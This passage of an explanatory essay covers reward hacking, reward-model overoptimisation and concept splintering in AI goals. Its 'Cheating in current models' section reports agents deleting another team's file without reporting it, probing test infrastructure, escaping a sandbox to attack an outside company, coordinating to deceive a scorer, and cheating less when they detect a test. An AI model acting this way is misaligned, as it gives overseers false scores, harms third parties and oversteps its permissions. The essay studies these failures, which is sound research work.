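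To use the bound, a designer trains the agent on the proxy minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the example $\lambda$ is about 0.2, so the policy that always tampers scores roughly $100-0.2\times1{,}000=-100$, which is lower than the honest policy's score. But the penalty does not eliminate tampering. If the agent can choose how often to tamper, it does best by tampering about 6 times in 10,000 steps, nearly 600 times the original rate. The average goal score is then 0.94, compared with about 0 for the base policy, so this does not count as reward hacking under the definition. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether an average is the right way to judge rare disasters.

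A designer also has to know $r$. If the sample used to estimate it contained no tampering, the estimate is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

Developers already use a similar penalty when they train chat models on human feedback. It is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and compares the actions the old and new policies choose at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations the policies reach instead. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They also prefer $\chi^2$ because it grows much faster when an agent seeks out rare situations. For the policy that always tampers, the KL divergence is only about 14, while $\chi^2$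 is a million.

They tested these ideas in five environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
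|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. This is a small-scale version of falsifying the sensors. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political downsides of decisions, and a later theorem covers this kind of omission.

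The $\chi^2$ penalty captured about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not have identified. The method also helps least when people want the agent to do something new, because it works by keeping the agent close to behaviour they already have examples of.

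### Why a small error is not enough

Designers who learn a reward function from data usually check its average error on held-out examples. In the one-in-a-million case, the proxy is wrong by 200 in the tampering state and exactly right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.0002. But an agent that maximises the proxy scores −100 on the goal when it could have scored 1, a regret of 101.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, ICML 2025) proves a general version of this. A sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but how low it has to be depends on the data. For any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function has that error and still leads to high regret. If tampering occurs once in a billion situations instead of once in a million, the average error falls to 0.0000002 and the regret is still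 101.

Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when they added the kind of penalty used in training chat models. This is compatible with the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved, because that bound compares a policy with the base policy, which may itself be far from the best. The bound can also be negative, as it is for the policy that always tampers.

The result means that a good test score does not show that a reward function is safe to maximise. The function may be accurate enough to rank the answers a model gives today, but maximising it changes which answers the model gives.

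### Capability thresholds

Skill usually improves gradually, but its effect on the goal can be sudden. Suppose an agent can earn a proxy score of 1 honestly, or attempt to tamper. A successful attempt earns 100 and a failed one earns −1. If $p$ is its chance of success, tampering has the higher expected score when

$$100p-(1-p)>1$$

which is true when $p$ exceeds about 2%. An agent with a 1% chance never tries. At 3% it always tries, and if a failed attempt also costs −1 on the goal, the average goal score drops from 1 to about −4. A designer who watched the agent improve up to that point would have seen nothing but honest work.

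In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported sudden changes of this sort. They gave agents flawed rewards in four environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size, training time or how finely the agents could control their actions. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply at a threshold where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In the traffic simulator, small networks let the autonomous cars merge, while larger ones learned to hold them still so that the other cars could go faster.

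These experiments used small networks in simulators, and Laidlaw and colleagues later showed that staying near a base policy prevents the collapse in three of the same environments. The experiments are still good evidence that an agent's behavior below a threshold may be a poor guide to its behavior above that threshold.

Language models provided a smoother example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against a small one and watched the large one's score. One of their methods was to sample $n$ answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The large model's score followed the curve

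$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to 0 when $d$ is 10. The small model's score keeps rising throughout.

Larger reward models delayed and softened the decline. Making the language model larger had less effect. The larger model gained less from optimisation but passed its peak at about the same distance. In this experiment, the damage came from how far optimisation had gone, and the larger language model was no more prone to it.

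Researchers have since found ways to delay the decline. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores almost eliminated it when choosing among sampled answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found soon afterwards that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it, because all the models can make the same mistake. In the chat model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the harm, and the $\chi^2$ penalty did slightly better.

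### Cheating in current models

Language models now work as agents, with access to files, programs and sometimes the internet, so they have many more ways to reach a score. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One part of it measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

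*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Free space was a good proxy for tidy storage only as long as nobody deleted files that were in use.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
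|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, so the margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of models with similar rates therefore means little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

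The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%.

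Some of this cheating may come from misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models often described forbidden actions as allowed. But clearer instructions do not always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts. Adding a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

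### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence on this is mixed. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. In SpecBench, another coding benchmark, more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend. In the Gray Swan results, several of the strongest models have the lowest rates.

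Part of the explanation may be that getting better at programming helps an agent solve tasks honestly as well as cheat. If a pass earns the same reward either way, an agent that only wants to pass will cheat when cheating is more likely to succeed than trying to solve the task. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model may therefore stop cheating because it no longer needs to, and start again when the tasks get harder.

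Some observations fit this account. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the functions that evaluate the work. According to Rogero's summary, models that did not cheat on the standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. AISI saw its most extreme case in a task it had accidentally misconfigured, leaving no honest solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

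AISI concludes that a model's rate of cheating also depends heavily on how its developer trained it, including the training meant to align it. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) supports this. The researchers trained a large model on many real training environments that they knew to be exploitable, and it learned to exploit them. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to cheat, so the drop more likely comes from training or from finding the tasks easier. Højmark and colleagues' snapshots of o3 show that training can also increase cheating.

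Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut, and compared runs with and without an added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But if a model can recognise a test without being told, its score on that test will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. Testers use the cheating rate on tests as a proxy for the rate elsewhere, and such a model can break the correlation between the two.

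Cheating can also become more dangerous without becoming more frequent, because a more capable agent can do more when it cheats. Rogero finds that the methods have become more sophisticated even where the frequency has not risen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get a better score. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A benchmark that measures only the share of runs with cheating would count this attack the same as deleting a file.

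## When the human concept itself comes apart

In most of the cases so far, people shown the new situation could have given the right answer. For example, when an agent deletes another team's file to free up storage, anyone who reads the log can tell that it did the wrong thing. Sometimes, though, people cannot tell what the right answer is, because the new situation splinters their own concept too.

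### Unexpressed and undefined preferences

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of gap in what people tell an AI. A preference is unexpressed if people have it but haven't stated it in enough detail. For example, a robot that has to put one Lego block on top of another may flip a block over instead. Nobody told it that flipping doesn't count, but anyone would say so if asked. A preference is undefined if people have none for the new case. If asked, they may make up an answer on the spot, so more feedback may not help.

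Unexpressed preferences can be hard to infer from behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

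Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake, because it looks for the reward $R$ that best explains a path $\zeta$ through the world as it really is. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with $\tilde T$, the person's simplified picture of how the world works:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

The test used small mazes and a simulated walker that hadn't noticed the shortcuts. The walker could reach its favourite goal in only one of three mazes and settled for the other goal in the remaining two. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong favourite, while the joint method inferred the right one. A hundred people who watched the same paths also took account of what the walker didn't know.

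The woman's preference was definite all along, and a single question would have revealed it. By contrast, Armstrong told AXRP that how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth has no defined answer for people who have never worked one out. An undefined preference can still rule out many outcomes. Armstrong added that most of the answers people might give would lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without living humans.

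### Honour, gender roles and happiness

Armstrong's 2020 account of model splintering includes three examples of moral concepts at different stages. In the first, ancient Greek engineers build an AI, and Homer gives it the goal of increasing people's honour. Honour covered reputation, personal integrity, the privileges of birth, chastity and a readiness to take revenge. Armstrong expects that people in honour cultures would have been sure it was one thing. Today a person can have integrity without rank or fame, and most people would think less of someone for pursuing a vendetta. If Homer's AI were still running, it would have to choose between these meanings, and Homer had no reason to decide which mattered most.

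The concept of gender roles is still splintering. Armstrong imagines that Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of a mechanical computer, completes his machine and gives it the goal of protecting women. In middle-class England before 1870, if you knew that someone wore dresses in public, you could predict that she couldn't vote, that she couldn't own property if she was married, and that others expected her to run the household and guard her virginity. Gender predicts far less about a person now. In Babbage's time, "protect women" could have meant both keeping them safe from violence and keeping them out of public life. Many people today would call the second a harm.

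The concept of happiness may splinter in the future. Armstrong expects a happy person to have friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom of action, and a sense of identity that continues over time. He is confident that a happy being need not be made of carbon. But he thinks there is currently no answer to whether a being without continuity of experience could be happy. The table applies five of the usual signs of happiness to some hard cases.

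| Case | Feels well | Smiles | Usual brain chemistry | States "I am happy" | Remembers yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented person with anterograde amnesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that prints "I am happy" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Statue of a happy person | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Isolated brain that repeats one happy moment forever | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

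The program and the statue are easy cases. Each copies one outward sign of happiness, and people would reject both immediately, so they already have a preference against them and just haven't stated it.

The person with amnesia can enjoy an afternoon, but it is less clear whether they can be happy over a longer period, as in "I'm happy these days". The repeating brain, another of Armstrong's examples, is even harder to classify. It feels well and wants the moment to go on, but it has no friends or projects, and its future is the same as its past.

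People give the features unequal weight, so counting them does not settle these cases. The brain has two of the five, and so does a smiling statue with a loudspeaker that says "I am happy", but nobody would hesitate to say that the statue is not happy. The features mostly occur together in ordinary life, so people have never had to decide exactly how much each one counts.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts about the physical world have gaps like this. He called this "open texture" in English. The original German phrase was *die Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether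 the word applies.

Waismann asked what we should say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and our use of "cat" doesn't determine which. He also imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture in advance, because we don't know where the next gap will appear.

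The philosopher Simon Blackburn uses the example of "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Technology now allows a different woman to do each of these, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows when something speakers presupposed turns out to be false. This is very close to Armstrong's account of concepts as bundles of features.

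According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can respond by deciding whether the word covers the new cases, by letting it have several meanings, or by coining new terms such as "gestational mother". A word can keep several meanings indefinitely, since speakers can ask one another what they mean. An agent rewarded for helping mothers needs a score for each of the three women before it can act, even if nobody has decided which of them count as mothers.

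### Ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied how an agent might work out such scores for itself. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to the desirability of each state in the agent's ontology, or world-model. If the agent adopts a better model, the old utility function may not apply to any of the new model's states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

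His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined. *Ontology identification*, a later treatment of the problem, finds the same difficulty even in an instruction to make diamonds, so it isn't confined to vague goals.

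One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because the inputs are only a proxy for what the programmers want, and the agent may manipulate them.

He proposes a map $\phi$ from the new model to the old one. For each new state $s$, the map gives a probability $\phi(o\mid s)$ that it corresponds to the old state $o$. The new utility is then the average of the old ones:

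$$U_1(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

De Blanc finds $\phi$ by comparing how the two models behave. Both have a finite number of states and give probabilities for what each action leads to and what the agent will sense. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

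De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
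| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand on the second of the four squares. Under the same map, the new second square scores 1 and the middle square about 0.5. There is no clear answer to whether the middle square "is" the old second square, so 0.5 may be a fair compromise. But the score depends only on the structure of the models, not on why anybody wanted the agent there.

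That omission can matter even for the original goal. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible option, that the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. Suppose the programmer wanted the agent three steps from a heater at the left end. That position was the right end of the old corridor, but in the new one it is the fourth square, which scores 0. The programmer had this preference but hadn't stated it, so they could correct the mistake in a sentence, but comparing the two models would not have revealed it.

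De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for certain kinds of model and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. *Ontological crisis*, an Alignment Forum entry, gives the example of believers who lose their faith in God and have to rebuild goals that depended on it.

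Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that a new theory of what things are made of should by default leave our ordinary values in place, just as a new theory of astronomy still has to explain why the sun appears to rise each morning. This is good advice for temperature and diamonds, where the everyday cases stay the same and only the explanation changes. It helps less with honour, because the society that gave the concept its everyday cases no longer exists.

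### Concepts that divide because of AI

AI systems can themselves create the cases that divide a concept. In one of two examples from *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparency" then divides into clear explanation, which the system provides, and faithful explanation, which it may not.

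The other example is consent. An assistant learns to get users' explicit approval before doing anything important. Over time it builds a close rapport with users, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and they begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but it may no longer reflect a free choice.

Spizzirri argues that retraining on new preference data won't solve this, because people will express their preferences in the old vocabulary. The transparency example gives little support to that claim. Users who learned that an explanation was invented would say they wanted the true one, and developers could collect that feedback as soon as they noticed the problem. Consent is harder, because people have no settled view of how much influence a trusted companion should be allowed to have, and the people we would normally ask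 are the users whose consent is in doubt.

Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights for a designer to discover. An AI can keep the values separate until it acts, but then it has to weigh them, choose arbitrarily or leave the decision to a person. Spizzirri thinks a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs. He doesn't object to writing values down.

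Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that AIs will constantly have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is much of what philosophers do. Some cases may have no objectively correct extension, but people still care which one an AI chooses. For example, two people could start from the same values, refine them carefully and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments.

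If the way people extend concepts is particular to humans, intelligence alone won't make an AI extend them the same way. Carlsmith compares the training it would need to raising someone in a culture, and contrasts this with mathematics, which all rational beings might develop in similar ways. He expects a superintelligent AI to *know* how humans would extend a concept, but getting it to extend its own concepts that way is harder.

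His main worry is manipulation. An advanced AI could predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser, and nobody has fully worked out which uses of that ability would be manipulative. Asking people may not help if the AI can predict which wording of the question will get a yes and which a no.

Carlsmith also gives reasons not to exaggerate the problem. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that killing everyone is wrong. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its conduct will meet fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Doubtful cases also often matter less. Someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because the features that make the case doubtful also remove much of the reason to value it. An exception is the brain that repeats one happy moment, which has everything of value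 to someone who thinks only feeling well matters but almost nothing of value to someone else.

### Discovery or choice

Philosophers have long disputed whether a concept has a correct extension, and the best case that it does comes from science. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people had in mind. People once identified gold by its spectrum and now define it by atomic number. On this view, they discovered what the concept had always referred to rather than changing it. Whether Waismann's radioactive metal is gold would then be a question for physicists. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a related criticism, that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. There may be a fact about whether the metal is gold even if we don't know it.

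Someone could say the same about values. Perhaps happiness has an underlying nature, and brain research will reveal whether the person with amnesia is happy. Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts, can likewise treat what a moral concept applies to as something to discover.

Shapiro and Roberts reply that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither is wrong. Scientists can establish exactly what happens in the repeating brain, but people who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether to make more such brains. Armstrong therefore thinks people will choose the future boundaries of "happiness". He said on AXRP that there is no true essence of human value for us to discover.

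Although this is a choice, Armstrong insists that some answers are clearly better than others, and that statues of happy people should not count. He also sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the declaration that "all men are created equal", though the men who wrote it intended nothing of the kind. A realist can read the same history as the gradual discovery of what equality always required. Armstrong thinks that if people started again from their instincts about fairness, they might arrive at something quite different from legal equality.

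We can't rerun history to see whether separate societies would reach the same idea of equality, and the result might not settle the dispute anyway. Agreement could come from a moral fact or just from shared human psychology, and if the societies disagreed, some of them could be wrong.

The two views lead to different reward functions. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and two candidate reward functions for happiness. The first rewards only repeating brains and has a weight of 0.6, and the second rewards only lives that continue and has a weight of 0.4.

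If there is a fact to find, the weights are probabilities. The agent should look for evidence, and with enough of it one weight should approach 1. Until then, it should avoid irreversible commitments. The designers can also hope that a more intelligent agent will get closer to the truth than they could.

If the extension is partly a choice, evidence may never change the weights, because they represent how much each candidate counts. The designers then have to decide who sets the weights and how people can revise the decision later. The result also depends heavily on how the agent combines the candidates. If it maximises the weighted sum $0.6a+0.4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the units spent on each, it will spend all 100 on repeating brains. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms instead, though he calls this kind of conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method. Maximising $0.6\ln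 a+0.4\ln b$ gives 60 units to repeating brains and 40 to the other candidate.

The case for treating this as a choice is stronger for concepts like honour and happiness, since nobody has identified an underlying property that settles what counts as either, as atomic number did for gold. But if designers wrongly assume that there is a fact to find, their agent may treat people's improvised answers as evidence and become confident in something nobody decided. Designers who wrongly assume that there is only a choice may settle by vote a question that more research would have answered.

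## Is value splintering one problem or several?

Armstrong uses one name for an agent that runs past a coin, an AI that recalibrates the sensors behind its reward, and a concept of honour that people can no longer apply. Researchers who study any one of these usually call it something else. The shared name is most useful if the cases are similar enough for the same remedies to work.

### How the terms differ

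*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in training and deployment. *Underspecification* means that several rules fit the training data about equally well but give different answers elsewhere. The table compares these with the terms from earlier sections.

| Term | What changes | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The inputs | Possibly nothing |
| Underspecification | Nothing yet | The training data, which leave the learned goal open |
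| Goal misgeneralisation | The inputs | The learned goal |
| Reward hacking | Usually the agent's powers | The reward function |
| Ontological crisis | The agent's model | The reward function, and sometimes the human concept behind it |
| Value splintering | The inputs, the model or the powers | The reward function, the learned goal or the human concept |

A large distribution shift doesn't always cause value splintering. Suppose the factory that sorts rubes and bleggs used to receive equal numbers of each, and now receives one rube for every 99 bleggs. A machine that guesses "rube" whenever it can't see an object clearly will now make far more mistakes. But every rube is still a smooth, red, dark cube, so "one point per red object" and "one point per cube" still give the same score as each other for any object. The machine needs to change how it guesses, but its goal works as well as before.

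Some cases are both goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. Suppose a language model is trained on coding tasks with a grader that is accurate on every task, so aiming to write working code would earn as much reward as aiming for the grader's approval. If the model learns to aim for approval, that is goal misgeneralisation, because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Later the model gets a task with a faulty grader, which accepts any program that prints the expected number. The model writes a program that prints the number without calculating it, which is reward hacking. Developers could have prevented this failure by fixing either fault, since a model that aimed to do what the user wanted would have written the real program, and a better grader would have rejected the fake one.

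Value splintering also covers cases that the machine learning terms do not. In *“Generalised” models*, his slides for the Topos Institute, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. For a time such a person could be loyal to Croatia, the party and the federation at once. When Yugoslavia broke up, these loyalties came into conflict. Nobody had gamed a measure or learned the wrong goal from a reward. The person had strong preferences but had never needed to rank them.

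Armstrong also separates extending a goal from improving one's concepts in general. Scientists refined the concept of heat but discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. As he points out in the second *Value generalisation Theory of Change* post, an AI told to avoid human suffering can't discard "suffering" when the concept becomes hard to apply. He adds that unlimited observation and computation would be enough to find good predictive concepts, but extending a goal also takes moral choices that observation doesn't supply. Moral realists might dispute the last point, but the contrast with vitalism doesn't depend on it. The term "distribution shift" covers both a system that predicts badly and one that pursues the wrong thing, so it doesn't distinguish the two problems.

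### The dispute over two causes

A reader of Armstrong's 2020 account objected that an image classifier can fail without refining its model, as when one trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat. He wanted to distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar inputs, which happen to a system, from failures caused by a system refining its own model.

He cared about the difference because it affects prevention. Designers can deal with unfamiliar inputs by improving the system's surroundings or helping it detect when its inputs are unfamiliar. They can deal with refinement by changing the learning system so that dangerous refinements become less likely. He accepted that once something has gone wrong, the remedies, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same. Armstrong replied that what we learn about one situation may apply to the other. He was most interested in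 what an agent can do when it suspects something has gone wrong, ideally without anyone turning it off.

Armstrong's reply works for agents that already know they have a problem. When somebody moves the coin in CoinRun, or the grid manager learns what the calibration software does, two goals that used to lead to the same actions start to lead to different ones. A suitably designed agent could stop and ask in either case, but the two agents would need different ways to detect the problem. An agent that re-examines its goal whenever its model changes would detect the problem when it learned about the software, but not when the coin was moved, because nothing in its network would have changed. So the reader's distinction matters for detection as well as prevention.

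The reader also proposed defining the reward only over features that every later model will keep, such as sensor readings and motor commands, so that refinement would not damage it. De Blanc had already rejected goals based on sensory inputs because an agent may manipulate those inputs, as the grid manager does. The proposal would prevent an ontological crisis but would not address reward hacking, which counts against treating the two as one problem.

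On AXRP, Armstrong suggested that a gain in capability can also be treated as a change, and presumably an improvement, in the agent's world-model, since an agent that understands more approaches can do more. This fits the grid manager, which only had to learn what some software did. It fits less well if the manager already understood the software and somebody gives it the password, because its model of the air and the sensors stays the same and only its list of options grows. Armstrong's 2026 definition counts this as model splintering too, because the agent has realised that it has extra options. The definition is consistent, but it makes "a change of model" include almost any change that could affect what an agent does.

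### Splintering and underspecification

Commenting on the four definitions of March 2022, another reader asked how model splintering differs from underspecification. The reader also mentioned two closely related ideas: the *Rashomon effect*, where many different explanations fit the same phenomenon, and *predictive multiplicity*, where competing models of the same problem make conflicting predictions. The reader asked whether the only difference was that splintering came up in discussions of AI safety.

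Underspecification and splintering differ in timing. If "red" and "cube" fit the training data equally well, the task is underspecified from the start, but the reward splinters only if enough blue cubes or red eggs appear later. Developers can therefore look for underspecification before deployment, for example by training several copies of a system and checking where they disagree.

A reward can also splinter without being underspecified in the ordinary sense. The police AI's written rule about stopped hearts gave a definite answer in every case, but its designers would have written a different rule if they had foreseen heart transplants. Armstrong's formalism covers this case because it treats even a written reward as evidence about what people wanted, and that evidence could be extended in other ways.

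The reader also wondered whether splintering means that particular features, rather than the whole model, fail to generalise, and whether that distinction makes sense. The distinction makes sense for the AI that issues parking fines, which still works when "death" splinters. A test of the whole system's accuracy would correctly show no problem with this AI.

### Armstrong's argument for a single problem

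In 2026 Armstrong argued for something much stronger than a shared name. His subject was alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Goals refer to features of a model, and only through the model to the physical world.
2. Nobody can formally define human values for all possible futures.
3. Most alignment failures are failures to extend a goal to a new situation.
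4. Alignment therefore can't be divided into simpler problems, at least not without solving the problem of extending goals.

A goal that a person has written down clearly refers to features, but it is less clear that a trained network's goal does. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a tendency to move right, without representing "the right-hand end" internally. For a system like that, the features are part of how researchers describe its behaviour, not part of the system itself.

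Armstrong asks whether anyone could formally define "human" or "conscious mind" across all possible futures, down to the level of atoms. Those futures might include minds copied into software, hive minds, and mixtures of people and language models. Waismann's work on open texture supports his doubt.

But an AI doesn't have to cope with every possible future, as Armstrong pointed out in 2020. We don't need to settle how to treat a race of willing slaves if we never create one, and a sorting robot doesn't need a complete definition of rubes if people remove the odd objects first. A missing definition causes harm only if AI systems reach the situations it would have covered. Armstrong expects them to, because an AI that optimises hard will search the edge cases of its goal for unusually high scores. The traffic controllers that blocked the slip roads fit this description well, but the CoinRun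 agent wasn't looking for a high score when it ran past the coin.

### Are most failures failures to extend a goal?

Armstrong supports this step by redescribing well-known failures. In a Goodhart failure, designers extend a proxy from a setting where it was only a measure to one where it is a target. The *symbol grounding* problem, which is how to connect a symbol inside a system to the thing it represents, becomes a failure to keep that connection in new conditions. Wireheading is a mixture of these two failures. Adversarial examples are inputs an opponent builds to break the link between a system's features and the concept they stood for. In a perverse instantiation, an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted, and Armstrong sees this as an adversarial example that the AI applies to itself.

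He and Gorman had already applied the idea to safety methods. Attainable utility preservation, a proposal by Turner and colleagues, tries to limit an agent's power and side effects by preserving how well it could achieve various goals. This works in typical situations, but he and Gorman wrote that in more general ones an agent can satisfy the formal definition without the intended limits on its power and side effects.

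These redescriptions are fair, but they are easy to produce. Whenever a method works at first and fails later, some assumption it relied on has stopped holding, and one can call that a failure to extend. Armstrong warned in 2020 that "cure-alls cure nothing", having found that he could connect almost every recent AI safety post he had read to model splintering.

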